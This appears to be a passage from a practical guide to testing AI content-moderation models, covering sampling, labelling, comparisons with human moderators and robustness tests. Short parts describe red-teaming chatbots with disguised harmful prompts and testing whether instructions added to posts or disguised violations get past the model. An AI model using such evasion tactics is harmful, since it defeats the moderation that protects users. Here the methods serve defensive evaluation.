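Some posts in a test set reveal a person's illness, crime or religion. Pinterest's system samples content without user identities, restricts access to the samples and limits how long it keeps them. The team needs to know which posts share an author so that it can split the test set by account, but a random code can replace the account name. Faces and voices are harder to remove, because the model may need them to judge the video.

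Public posts are still personal data under European law. Wei and colleagues relied on the GDPR's provisions for legitimate interests and scientific research. A company that tests a product for its own use can't assume that the research provisions apply to it. The company should also decide what happens when an author deletes a post. Removing the post from the test set respects the author's choice, but after many deletions the set may no longer represent the original traffic, in which case the team will need a new sample.

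### Material that nobody may collect freely

Some harmful content is illegal even to possess. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the new law, states that creating, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, is a crime in Britain. A platform there can't collect or generate such images to measure a model's recall. Yet under Ofcom's new rules, large platforms will have to detect abuse images that aren't on any hash list.

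The Act creates a defence for authorised testers, but it serves a different purpose. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), written while the law was still a bill, defines the permitted activity as testing whether a technology can create prohibited material or help to create it. That would cover trying to get an image generator to produce abuse images despite its safeguards, but the definition doesn't mention testing how well a moderation model recognises such images. Ministers can attach conditions to each authorisation. The defence also extends to extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent, according to Hanson's *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025). Parts of the Act still depended on further regulations in July 2026, according to *Crime and Policing Act*, a guide by the law firm DWF.

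Organisations can lawfully do some of the work without holding the images:

- For known images, they can use hash matching. The Internet Watch Foundation offers small businesses a tool for this, IWF's *Image Intercept*.
- They can measure false alarms on lawful pictures that a model might confuse with abuse, such as family beach photographs or medical illustrations, with the privacy protections that pictures of children require.
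- To measure recall on new images, they would need a body that may lawfully hold such material to run the model and return only the counts. British police have a database of millions of files. The foundation is one of the few organisations with a licence to search for this material online, according to CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025). Whether either could run such a test depends on its legal powers and its willingness.

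If no such body will run the test, the recall remains unknown, and an organisation should not treat a high score on adult pornography or violence as a substitute.

Random samples can contain illegal images, so the team should run hash matching on every sample before anyone labels it and give labellers a procedure for reporting suspected abuse images without copying them. Laws differ between countries, so a company needs legal advice before it moves a test set across a border.

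### Sampling prompts and AI outputs

For a chatbot or image generator, each sampled item should be a prompt with its output, plus any earlier messages that affect their meaning. A random sample of conversations from the service's logs shows how often harmful outputs occur in ordinary use and how often the checking model interrupts harmless ones. The sample should include outputs that the present filter withheld, or it will omit the harm that the filter caught. Chatbot conversations can be more private than public posts, so the limits on access and storage should be stricter.

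Ordinary users rarely try to get around a chatbot's safeguards, so a random sample may contain few attacks or none. The team also needs deliberately provocative prompts. Some should ask for harmful material openly, while others should hide the request in a story, a photograph or a series of innocent questions. The set should also include harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a worried parent's question about the signs of an overdose.

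A large set of provocative prompts may produce few harmful responses. If a chatbot refuses 95% of 2,000 such prompts, at most 100 responses are harmful, and recall on responses can be estimated only from those. If the checking model also labels prompts, evaluators can score its prompt labels on all 2,000.

The team has to keep the results on random and provocative prompts separate. Posts in a stratified sample are weighted by how many posts each one represents, but nobody knows how many real attacks an invented prompt represents, so a recall of 90% on provocative prompts doesn't predict recall on live traffic. When the developer updates the chatbot, the team should rerun the same prompts and label the new outputs, because the old outputs no longer show what users would receive.

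## Labelling the test set and comparing the model with human moderators

Once the team has drawn its posts, people have to label them, and any mistakes they make end up in the model's score.

### The labelling procedure

Labellers need to know the policy and understand the post's language the way its users do, slang included. Before they start on the test set, they should label a hundred or so practice posts, compare answers and write down how they settled the differences. Each test post then goes through four steps:

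1. Two reviewers label it independently. They see and hear what the post's audience did and, for a chatbot's response, the prompt as well. Neither sees the other's answer or the model's verdict.
2. Each reviewer records a verdict, a category, the rule behind it and where the evidence is (picture, speech or text).
3. If the two differ, a more experienced reviewer decides, also without seeing the model's verdict.
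4. The team keeps every answer along with the final label, because it will need the disagreements later.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how seeing a model's answers affects people's labels. They hired 410 online workers to tag excerpts from community conversations with themes from a list. Five people tagged each excerpt, and the majority vote set the final labels. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its own answers were the same in both cases.

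The suggestions also made the labellers look more reliable. All five workers chose only 8% of GPT-4's tags when they worked unaided, but 38% when the tags were highlighted. High agreement between labellers is therefore weak evidence of reliability if they all saw the same suggestions. The suggestions did not save time either. Trained moderators may be harder to influence than online workers with a loosely defined task, but hiding the model's verdict from them has no drawback.

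Double labelling also means that more people have to look at disturbing material. The team can blur images, mute the sound, limit the hours spent on graphic posts, offer counselling and let reviewers skip a post. *HateBuffer* (2025) applies this approach to text, with a system that modifies hateful posts before moderators read them. Such a filter can hide the detail that decides a case, so reviewers need a way to switch it off for a single post.

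### How labelling errors distort a score

Suppose a test set has 10,000 random posts, of which 300 are harmful. The model flags 240 of the harmful posts and 97 of the 9,700 harmless ones. The scores it gets depend on the labels:

| Reference labels | Measured recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 240 / 300 = 80% | 240 / 337 = 71% |
| Errors unrelated to the model's | 217 / 367 = 59% | 217 / 337 = 64% |
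| Errors shared with the model | 288 / 318 = 91% | 288 / 337 = 85% |

In the second row, reviewers overlook 10% of the harmful posts and wrongly label 1% of the harmless ones (97 posts) as harmful. The model correctly leaves 96 of those 97 alone, but the test counts each of the 96 as a miss. Even a perfect model would have a measured recall of only 74% (270 / 367), so a model could reach a pass mark of 80% only by repeating some of the reviewers' errors.

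In the third row, the reviewers miss 30 harmful posts that the model also missed, and they agree with 48 of its false alarms. This could happen because they saw the model's labels, or because some posts used a dialect that the reviewers didn't understand and the model misclassified.

Labelling harmless posts as harmful distorts measurements most when harmful posts are rare. Dobi and colleagues found the same when estimating how common harmful posts are on Pinterest, so they tune their labelling prompts mainly to avoid false positives.

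Double labelling catches most of these errors if the reviewers make them independently. With the error rates in the second row, two reviewers would disagree on about 246 posts, which would go to the third reviewer. They would both be wrong on only about four. But if both misunderstand the same slang, they'll agree on the wrong label and the error will go unnoticed.

### Model error, labelling error or unclear rule

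In the second row, the model and the labels differ on 270 posts, and the label is wrong on 120 of them. To find the wrong labels, the team can ask two experienced reviewers who haven't seen the posts to judge all 270 without knowing which verdict came from the model.

| Fresh reviewers' conclusion | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Both confirm the label under the same rule | Model error | Count it against the model |
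| Both reach the model's verdict | Labelling error | Correct the label for every system in the test |
| They split, or rely on different rules | Unclear rule | Ask the policy team to decide |
| Both need material that is missing | Incomplete evidence | Complete the item or mark it inconclusive |

The video study by Levi and colleagues contains clear examples of model error and human labelling error. All six models wrongly classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug, alcohol or tobacco content. All six also classified a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, as death and injury. The human reviewer had labelled that video safe, and a senior colleague corrected the label.

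The fresh reviewers should recheck a random sample of posts where the model and the label agree, mixed in with the posts where they differ. Rechecking only the posts where they differ would expose 120 of the 127 wrong labels in the second row of the earlier table, but none of the 78 in the third, because there the model made the same mistakes.

### The Zefr study

Levi and colleagues work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid appearing next to unsuitable videos. They drew 500 videos from each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which advertisers such as alcohol brands need to avoid. Nearly half the videos came from TikTok, a third from YouTube and the rest from Facebook and Instagram. About a third were in English. The researchers left out extremely graphic material, so the results provide little evidence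 about the videos that are hardest on moderators.

Professional reviewers watched up to the first minute of each video. The models answered yes-or-no questions about the same footage, such as "does the video feature alcohol?", and a single "yes" put the video in the category.

| | F1, text only | F1, with images or video | Precision | Recall | Cost for 1,500 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.83 | $419 |
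| GPT-4o mini | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.85 | $25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.96 | $28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.98 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.95 | $28 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | $459 |
| Human reviewers | – | – | 0.98 | 0.97 | $974 |

The human reviewers' F1 was 0.98. By these figures, they made about 41 mistakes, while Flash-Lite made about 158 and cost one thirty-fifth as much. Using human reviewers instead of Flash-Lite therefore cost an extra $946, or about $8 for each of the 117 mistakes avoided. An advertiser who loses more than that from a misplaced ad would do better to pay for human reviewers. These costs include only review time at an hourly rate for the humans and computing for the models.

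Images helped most with death, injury and conflict, where Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 rose from 0.79 to 0.91. Its F1 rose by only 0.01 on drugs and didn't rise on children's content. GPT-4o gained nothing overall from images, which made up $381 of its $419 bill. It would have done equally well on text alone for about $38. The two model families' results aren't directly comparable, because Gemini received the video file while GPT-4o received only still frames from each change of shot. Levi and colleagues suggest that Gemini may understand video better or that GPT may rely more on text, but they didn't test either explanation.

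Images are worth paying for only in some tasks. *Paying for Too Many Tokens?* (2026) reports scores of about 0.71 on TikTok videos with either text or frames alone, and 0.82 to 0.83 with both. In judging the sentiment of a dialogue, frames added cost without improving the result, because the transcript already contained the necessary information.

GPT-4o's recall on death, injury and conflict was 0.64, so it missed about 99 of 276 risky videos. Its precision there was 0.94, so it may simply have used a stricter definition of risky. The models generally did worse on non-English videos and made errors on ambiguous words. The Gemini models labelled adult content about "sex toys" as children's content, probably because of the word "toys". All six models failed to label a children's story as children's content when the storyteller wore a furry costume.

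### How good is the human score?

The 0.98 comes from a senior colleague who checked a sample of the reviewers' work. Levi and colleagues describe the sample as representative but don't give its size. Because the senior colleague checked existing labels rather than labelling from scratch, they may have accepted doubtful ones, much as the workers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment accepted GPT-4's suggestions. The models were scored against the same reviewers' labels, so a model that labelled a video correctly was marked wrong if the reviewer had made a mistake that nobody noticed.

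If 79 of the 1,500 labels (5.3%) were wrong and Flash-Lite was right on all of them, the reviewers and the model would each have made 79 mistakes. This is an extreme case, because a model will usually share some of the reviewers' errors. The reviewers were probably better than these models, but it is uncertain by how much.

Zefr has a commercial interest in the result. A finding that models are cheap but people are still more accurate suits a company in a field that typically combines the two. However, the models were less accurate than people, and Zefr published the dataset, so others can relabel the videos and repeat the test. In a follow-up with the same videos, Bachar and colleagues, several of whom also work for Zefr, found that models were right about 80% to 90% of the time.

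### Newer comparisons

Zefr's models date from 2024 and early 2025. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues (2026) compared newer multimodal models with a single human reviewer, using policy experts' labels as the reference. A majority vote of three models had better recall and a lower false positive rate than a typical single model, and it closed most of the gap to the human reviewer. They describe this as on par with human review, though they report that a small gap remained. They also found that a majority vote of three people gave measurably different results from one person, so "human performance" depends on how many people a platform normally assigns to a post.

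Costs have fallen too. At Zefr's rates, processing a million videos with Flash-Lite would have cost about $18,500. *UNIVID* (2026) puts the cost at $4,830 with GPT-4.1, $3,444 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $180 with a small model trained for moderation. The two systems prepare videos and write answers differently, so the figures give only a rough idea of the change.

Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, compared the decisions of an AI-assisted system and professional moderators on ten uncivil comments from the news site AOL. The system and the moderators agreed on six comments and disagreed on both of those in the hate speech category. Ten comments are far too few to estimate an error rate. The system's decision determined only whether a comment was published before or after a person checked it, so some of the disagreement may have arisen because the system and the moderators were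 deciding different things.

### Designing a fair comparison

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. Published comparisons often leave out such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 reported a human baseline, but only one gave a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution.

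To compare judgment on the tablets video, a fair test would give the reviewer and the model the same clip, caption and policy. If the model receives the seller's last five posts, the reviewer should too. The reviewer should also have the same time limit as moderators at work, because a decision made in ten minutes doesn't show how a moderator would do in thirty seconds. A team can add a second round to compare human and model moderation as each would work in practice. In that round, the reviewer could look up a slang term, while the model would receive only its usual frames.

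The test should include both ordinary reviewers, whose work the model might take over, and experts, who show what careful review can achieve. A separate panel should supply the reference labels without seeing the model's or the participants' answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, calls for developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. A moderation team should also report which languages the participants speak and how long they have worked with the policy.

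Having the model and the reviewers judge the same posts also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose both judge the same 1,000 posts. The model alone is right on 60, the reviewers alone are right on 40, and they are both right or both wrong on the rest. The model's accuracy is two percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from just above 0 to 4. If they had judged different sets of 1,000 posts and each been right about 90% of the time, the interval would have run from about −0.6 to 4.6, and the team couldn't have told which was better. These intervals treat posts as independent, so the team should also spread the work over enough reviewers that one unusually strict person can't decide the result.

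### Model alone, person alone, or both

A third arm of the test should measure people and the model working together. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 AI-written sentences that raters had to check for factual accuracy:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
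| AI, with its least confident cases going to people | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but they improved the result because they made mistakes on different sentences. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority of human raters was right 71.3% of the time.

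Fact-checking is a different task from moderation, but *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) supports a similar conclusion for tweets. Full automation would either remove a lot of harmless content or leave up a substantial share of the hate speech. In a simulation, human moderators who reviewed the posts the AI ranked highest could prevent most engagement with hateful tweets, though moderating Arabic took at least ten times as many people as moderating German for a similar effect.

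### Do reviewers defer to a wrong verdict?

Combining people with a model fails if the people repeat its mistakes. Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of presenting the AI's help. Raters who saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning or its confidence did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence did better than unaided raters when the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

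As the raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence then stopped helping, and the version with verdicts and confidence reduced their accuracy on the hard cases. A test on new recruits may therefore overstate how much the same tool would help experienced moderators.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a task closer to moderation. They asked 300 people in Germany to report illegal posts with an AI assistant's help and to choose the law each post broke. For half of them, the assistant highlighted one law and gave a reason; for the others, it listed arguments for and against several laws.

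| | AI right | AI wrong | Median time when AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% correct | 46.0% correct | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% correct | 74.0% correct | 236 seconds |

By these figures, the single suggestion gives better results only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. Plausible mistakes, such as naming the incitement law when the post broke the hate speech law, did the most damage. The participants were ordinary users, and trained moderators might do better.

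Professional training may not be enough to stop people deferring to an AI, however. PsyPost reports on an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers in Greece graded student work that came with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from an AI system or a colleague. In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, one of the researchers describes teachers deferring to the AI and leaving its errors uncorrected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If moderators can accept a verdict with one click but must write an explanation to reject it, the interface encourages them to defer.

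Some moderators instead ignore the model, so they don't copy its errors but don't benefit from its correct verdicts either. According to ForkLog, 12 of 13 moderators interviewed by Bloomberg found their work harder after AI arrived, and one said the suggestions were wrong so often that she and her colleagues ignored them. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) found that professional moderators often ignored generic explanations, while structured ones cut their decision time by 7.4%.

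An organisation can measure both tendencies with its own moderators. It needs posts with reliable labels, including some that the model gets wrong. One group of moderators judges the posts unaided, and another judges them with the model's verdicts shown. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) uses such a comparison for court rulings. It counts over-reliance as the cases where assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation and unassisted reviewers got the answer right. The assisted reviewers followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from the correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. Counting how often reviewers agree with the model can't show over-reliance, because they may agree for good reasons.

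### When competent reviewers disagree

Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) argue in *Rethinking Ground Truth* that subjective questions may not have the single correct label we have assumed so far, and that a majority vote hides legitimate differences. They used 300 TikTok videos about a German state election, all of which the platform had removed. Annotators largely agreed on whether a video was political, with a score of 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that can handle several labellers and missing answers), but they agreed much less on whether it was intolerant, with a score of 0.48.

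For the disputed questions, Ruiz and colleagues compared the model's answers with the spread of human answers. If three of five annotators call a video intolerant and the model does so in all five runs, its penalty is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. If the model does so in three of five runs, the penalty is zero. The average penalty across the videos is called the Brier score, and lower is better. On intolerance, the medium-sized Gemma 3 scored 0.17 and the largest 0.31, although the two did about equally well on the clearer questions.

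The measure shows whether a model is overconfident on disputed posts. It shouldn't replace precision and recall, because a model that gave every video the average human score could do fairly well without distinguishing between videos. A platform also has to leave each post up or take it down, however much people disagree about it.

Barnoy argues that professional moderators' decisions aren't a neutral reference because they apply their employer's priorities. The moderators approved about half of the ten AOL comments, whereas 863 registered users would have kept two thirds. In about a third of their decisions to keep a comment, though, the users accepted that it was toxic and objected only to removing it. Labellers should therefore judge whether a post breaks the rule separately from what should happen to it, and the reference label needs only the first judgement. A test against professional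 labels can show that a model applies the company's policy, but users may still find that policy too strict.

Some disagreements come from mistakes, which reviewers can resolve by discussing the post. If two people who know the policy still disagree after discussion, the person responsible for the policy should decide what the rule means, add the case to the written policy and have the affected posts relabelled. The rules will still leave some posts open to judgment, and the team should mark these as disputed and report them separately.

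Suppose the model finds 216 of 240 clearly harmful posts and 24 of 60 that the adjudicator labelled harmful but colleagues still dispute. Its recall is 90% on the clear posts, 40% on the disputed ones and 80% overall. Dropping the disputed posts from the test set would overstate how well the model will perform in use, and reporting only the overall figure wouldn't show that it misses most of them. With both figures, the team can let the model act on clear cases and send disputed ones to human moderators. *Venire* (2024) describes a tool that predicts which cases moderators are likely to disagree on and sends them to a panel, so that the outcome doesn't depend on which moderator opened the post.

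## Testing by medium, language and context

An average can hide failure in a small language as well as in one category of harm. In this invented test, English posts selling drugs make up 90% of the harmful posts, so they largely determine the average:

| Harmful posts | Number | Found by the model | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug sales, English | 900 | 828 | 92% |
| Self-harm, English | 50 | 24 | 48% |
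| Drug sales, Welsh | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Self-harm, Welsh | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 872 | 87% |

If the model missed every Welsh post, its overall recall would still be 85%.

Splitting the results exposes the problem but leaves few posts in some groups. The 20% recall on Welsh self-harm posts has a 95% interval of 6% to 51%, too wide to tell whether the model handles self-harm worse in Welsh than in English. The test does show a problem with Welsh in general, since recall on all 50 Welsh posts is 40% (interval 28% to 54%), compared with an English interval of 88% to 91%. Self-harm makes up a larger share of the Welsh posts, which lowers the Welsh figure a little, but the gap is nearly as wide for drug sales alone.

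A few habits keep a team from mistaking noise for a difference:

- Print the number of posts and the interval beside every rate.
- Calculate an interval for the difference itself. Recalls of 82% and 68%, each measured on 100 posts, have overlapping intervals, yet the 14-point difference has an interval of 2 to 26 points and is probably real.
- Choose the comparisons before the test. If a team makes 20 independent comparisons and no real differences exist, it still has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. It should check any surprise on new posts.
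- Report a group with too few posts as unknown. A wide interval that includes zero doesn't show that two groups fare equally well.

### The TikTok audit

Saffari and Pierri's audit, published in August 2026, shows how hard these comparisons are with real videos. They set up automated accounts in France, Italy and Sweden with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 or 40. The accounts scrolled through TikTok's feed and searched in the local language for terms linked to harm, such as "casino" or "drugs", collecting 36,971 videos.

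To choose a model, the researchers drew 300 of these videos, 100 from each country. Two native speakers per country labelled them independently and then settled their disagreements together. The labellers were graduate students who worked from TikTok's public guidelines, so their labels may differ from a professional moderator's.

The researchers tested ten combinations of model and input, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-VL-32B, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Large 3. Gemini did best:

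| Input to Gemini | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption and transcript | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Whole video | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Eight frames, caption and transcript | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

No other model reached 0.30. Even the best setup found only 52 of the 100 harmful videos, and it wrongly flagged 24 of the 190 harmless ones. Newer models may do better, but a platform that needs 70% recall would have had to reject all ten setups.

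The whole video had the highest recall but a lower kappa than the eight frames. The lower kappa doesn't prove that frames work better, because only the prompt with frames included the caption. A fair comparison would include the caption in both prompts.

The researchers then ran Gemini on about a tenth of the videos, plus extra ones from groups that had too few, and got 5,227 usable verdicts from the eight-frame version. The whole project cost about $50 in model fees. Harmful videos made up 35% to 56% of search results, with the highest rates on the Italian accounts. But the rates were 3 to 12 percentage points higher when Gemini was given whole videos instead of eight frames, a difference about as large as some of those between countries.

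### Why agreement differed by country

| | France | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test videos labelled harmful | 19% | 48% | 35% |
| Kappa between the two labellers | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Kappa between Gemini and the final labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval for Gemini's kappa | 0.03–0.52 | 0.29–0.63 | 0.16–0.54 |
| Gemini's recall | 33% | 60% | 51% |
| Gemini's false positive rate | 8% | 14% | 17% |

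The first and last rows are calculated from the published scores. If Gemini had made errors at its Italian rates on the French mix of videos, its kappa would have been about 0.43. The rarity of harmful videos in France therefore explains only about 0.03 of the 0.17 gap in kappa between Italy and France.

The labels explain more, because the French labellers disagreed with each other most, and Gemini's kappa was 69% to 74% of the labellers' own in all three countries. Saffari and Pierri treat the labellers' agreement as a ceiling for the model. A model will struggle to match labels that people find hard to agree on, but it could exceed this ceiling, because labels that two people have discussed should be better than either person's first answer.

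Chance may also explain much of the 26-point gap between French and Italian recall. The French recall comes from only 18 harmful videos, and the interval for the gap is about 0 to 52 points.

None of this measures how well Gemini understands French, because when the French accounts only scrolled, 46% of the videos they received were in English and only 12% were in French. A team that wants to compare languages should group posts by their language, not by the user's country.

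### Correcting a rate for the model's errors

Organisations often use a model's flags to estimate how much harmful content there is in each language or country. These estimates can be badly wrong if the model's error rates differ between groups. For example, a model might have a 1% false positive rate in two languages, but a recall of 80% in the first and 40% in the second. If 5% of posts are harmful in both languages, the model will flag 4.95% of posts in the first and 2.95% in the second, so the second will look safer because the model misses more of its harmful posts.

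The correction starts from the two sources of flags. With π as the true share of harmful posts, *r* as recall and *f* as the false positive rate, the model flags a share

*m* = *r*π + *f*(1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this estimator to Rogan and Gladen in 1978. In the TikTok test, *r* is 52/100, or 0.52, and *f* is 24/190, or 0.126. The eight-frame version flagged 29.7% of the 5,108 videos that Gemini later judged in both formats. The corrected share is (0.297 − 0.126) / (0.52 − 0.126), or about 43%.

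Saffari and Pierri used a simpler correction, multiplying each country's flagged share by precision divided by recall. The factor was 1.50 for France, 1.34 for Italy and 1.21 for Sweden. Italy stayed highest at ages 13, 16 and 19. At age 40, France moved ahead with about 49%, against 38% for Italy and 33% for Sweden, because Gemini had missed a larger share of the harm in the French test videos than in the Italian or Swedish ones. The published figures for age 40 are not quite consistent. The paper ranks Italy first before correction, but Italy's corrected 38% implies an uncorrected share of about 28%, which is below France's 32%.

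The simpler method also assumes that precision stays the same when the share of harmful videos changes, which it generally doesn't. But the full formula does no better with the French data. It gives (0.32 − 0.08) / (0.33 − 0.08), or an implausible 96% harmful. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when recall is not much higher than the false positive rate, the formula divides by a small number, so a slight error in either rate changes the answer greatly. There are too few harmful French videos for the audit to show which country was worst at age 40.

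Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to harmful content, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. At Pinterest, they apply the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share of harmful views, or when the model's bias approaches the smallest change the team needs to detect. They measure the error rates on a random part of the same sample, since rates from a convenient set of old cases may not apply.

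### Videos without a verdict

In the TikTok audit, Google's safety filter refused 1.1% of videos, but the refusals were spread unevenly across topics. The filter refused about 4.8% of the results from searches for nudity and 2.6% from searches for sexually suggestive content, but almost none from searches for gambling, drugs or dangerous challenges. The harm rates left out refused videos, so they undercount the most explicit material.

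The search terms indicated the likely category for only 23 of the 64 refusals in the eight-frame run, so the rates for single categories are rough. Counting every video without a usable answer as harmful, then as harmless, moved the main overall rates by no more than one to three points. A platform should run the same two calculations for each category, because missing answers that barely change the overall rates can have a large effect on the rates for a single category, such as nudity.

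Evaluators should count technical failures separately from refusals. In the 300-video test, 14 files were too large for Qwen's video service, and 15 of GPT-4o-mini's eight-frame requests failed because the account had reached its credit limit. A larger file limit or a bigger budget would fix these failures, but not refusals caused by a safety filter. The results table should therefore have columns for "refused", "unreadable answer" and "technical failure" beside "flagged" and "not flagged".

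The team also has to test through the interface it will use in production, not just try a few posts in a chat window. *Dual Standards* (2026) found that Gemini and ChatGPT moderated sensitive statements more conservatively on their websites than through the programming interfaces that software uses.

### The tests to run

Each test below changes one thing about a post and compares the model's verdicts on the two versions. If the change could alter the correct verdict, human reviewers have to label the new version as well.

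| Test | What the team changes | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Removes the caption, sound or picture, one at a time | The verdict stays "harmful" after the part that made the post harmful has gone |
| Frames | Shifts the sampling times or adds frames | The verdict changes, or brief images go unnoticed |
| Language | Uses posts by native speakers, including dialect and slang | Recall falls or wrongful flags rise in one group |
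| Purpose | Pairs a harmful post with news, satire or condemnation of the same act | Both versions get the same verdict |
| Conversation | Adds the earlier messages | The verdict ignores them, or the model flags a reply for someone else's words |
| Repetition | Submits the identical input several times | The verdict varies |
| No verdict | Counts refusals and unreadable answers | They cluster in one category or language |
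| Group | Swaps only the group, party or government named | The verdict changes although the rule treats both alike |
| Evasion | Disguises the violation or adds an instruction to the model | A post that the model used to catch gets through |

### Medium and frames

If the team removed the caption and the spoken prices from the tablets video, a reviewer would no longer see an offer. If the model still returns "drugs", it is probably reacting to the sight of tablets and will also flag videos by pharmacists. If the model returns "drugs" with only the picture removed, the label may be right, since a spoken price list can be an offer by itself.

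Some models make little use of images. In the TikTok test, adding frames raised GPT-4o-mini's recall from 0.13 to 0.47, but Qwen's only from 0.12 to 0.24, so a platform would have gained little by paying to send Qwen images. The team should run this test on posts like Cui and colleagues' image-text pairs, which are harmless separately but harmful together, because a model can flag an openly violent picture without combining it with the text.

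The types of harm Gemini flagged also varied with the video format. It flagged more nudity, suggestive content and graphic scenes when given the whole video, and more harassment when given frames and text. Results for each category can therefore show which input is worth paying for.

The number of frames the model needs depends on how briefly a violation can appear. If one frame is sampled every five seconds, an image that is visible for two seconds has a 40% chance of being in the sample. Sampling every two seconds would always include it. The team can check this by shifting the sampling times on videos with known brief violations.

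Moderating speech from transcripts has a similar weakness, because a transcript omits tone, music and background sounds. *RedVox* (2026), a study of safety in speech models, still gave its judging model transcripts because models that judge audio directly perform poorly. A platform that relies on transcripts should test accented speech, singing and noisy recordings, and check whether a missed violation came from an error in the transcript or in the model's judgment.

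### Languages, dialects and slang

According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of earlier research, language models work substantially better in English. The review describes a ten-language version of HateCheck, for which native speakers wrote matching hateful and harmless cases. It also describes AfriHate, a collection in fifteen African languages on which results varied greatly by language. AfriHate's creators point to places where platforms left abuse up and removed harmless posts that contained a blocklisted word. A team that measured only recall would miss these wrongful removals.

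Native speakers should write or collect the test posts. Posts translated from English test the grammar but leave out local slang, which may cause the worst errors. The Zefr study found errors over "sex toys" and weaker results on non-English videos, which are both reasons to check ambiguous words in every language.

Slang is hardest to judge when a word can be either an insult or a sign of belonging. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the affected community labelled each post. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 between the systems and the majority label. For the slur aimed at Black people, nearly every system agreed with the community less often than chance would predict. WildGuard, a safety classifier, flagged every reclaimed use of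 all three slurs.

Those results probably overstate the problem for a new system. Most of the models were from 2024 or earlier, and WildGuard's developers built it to check conversations with chatbots, not standalone posts. The labellers also had to assume the author belonged to the community, which a moderator often can't know.

Fixing such errors in the prompt may cause others. When the study's researchers told ShieldGemma, another safety classifier, that reclaimed language was allowed, its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its scores dropped for derogatory posts too, so it may also have let more real abuse through. After any such change, the team should rerun the harmful posts as well as the harmless ones.

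### Purpose, conversation and repetition

For the purpose test, the team should build sets of posts that share a picture and as many words as possible but differ in purpose. Wang and Song (2026) found in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* that MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech to challenge it. The model sometimes flagged a post for the quoted words even when its explanation noted that they were a quotation.

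The test sets should also include harmful posts that look excusable. CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors online antisemitism, told the Oversight Board in October 2026 that people use humour and disclaimers to get hateful posts past moderation. A model that allows everything marked "satire" would handle real satire correctly but miss hateful posts that carry the same label.

Many evaluations count a pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. In Wang and Song's tests, that score was within 0.008 of the product of the two separate accuracies, so it added almost no information to them. Pairs still help the team find the cause of an error, but it can report ordinary recall and false positive rates for the two halves.

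The surrounding conversation can make a harmless-looking post a violation, or the reverse. "Yes, two bags please" is harmless under a bakery's photo but may be a drug order under the tablets video. "I'll kill you" may be a joke between two people playing a game. Labellers should judge each post once alone and once with its thread, and the model should be given the same material as the labellers each time. CyberWell also lists usernames and comments as places where violations appear, so some test items should have the violation in the username or a comment.

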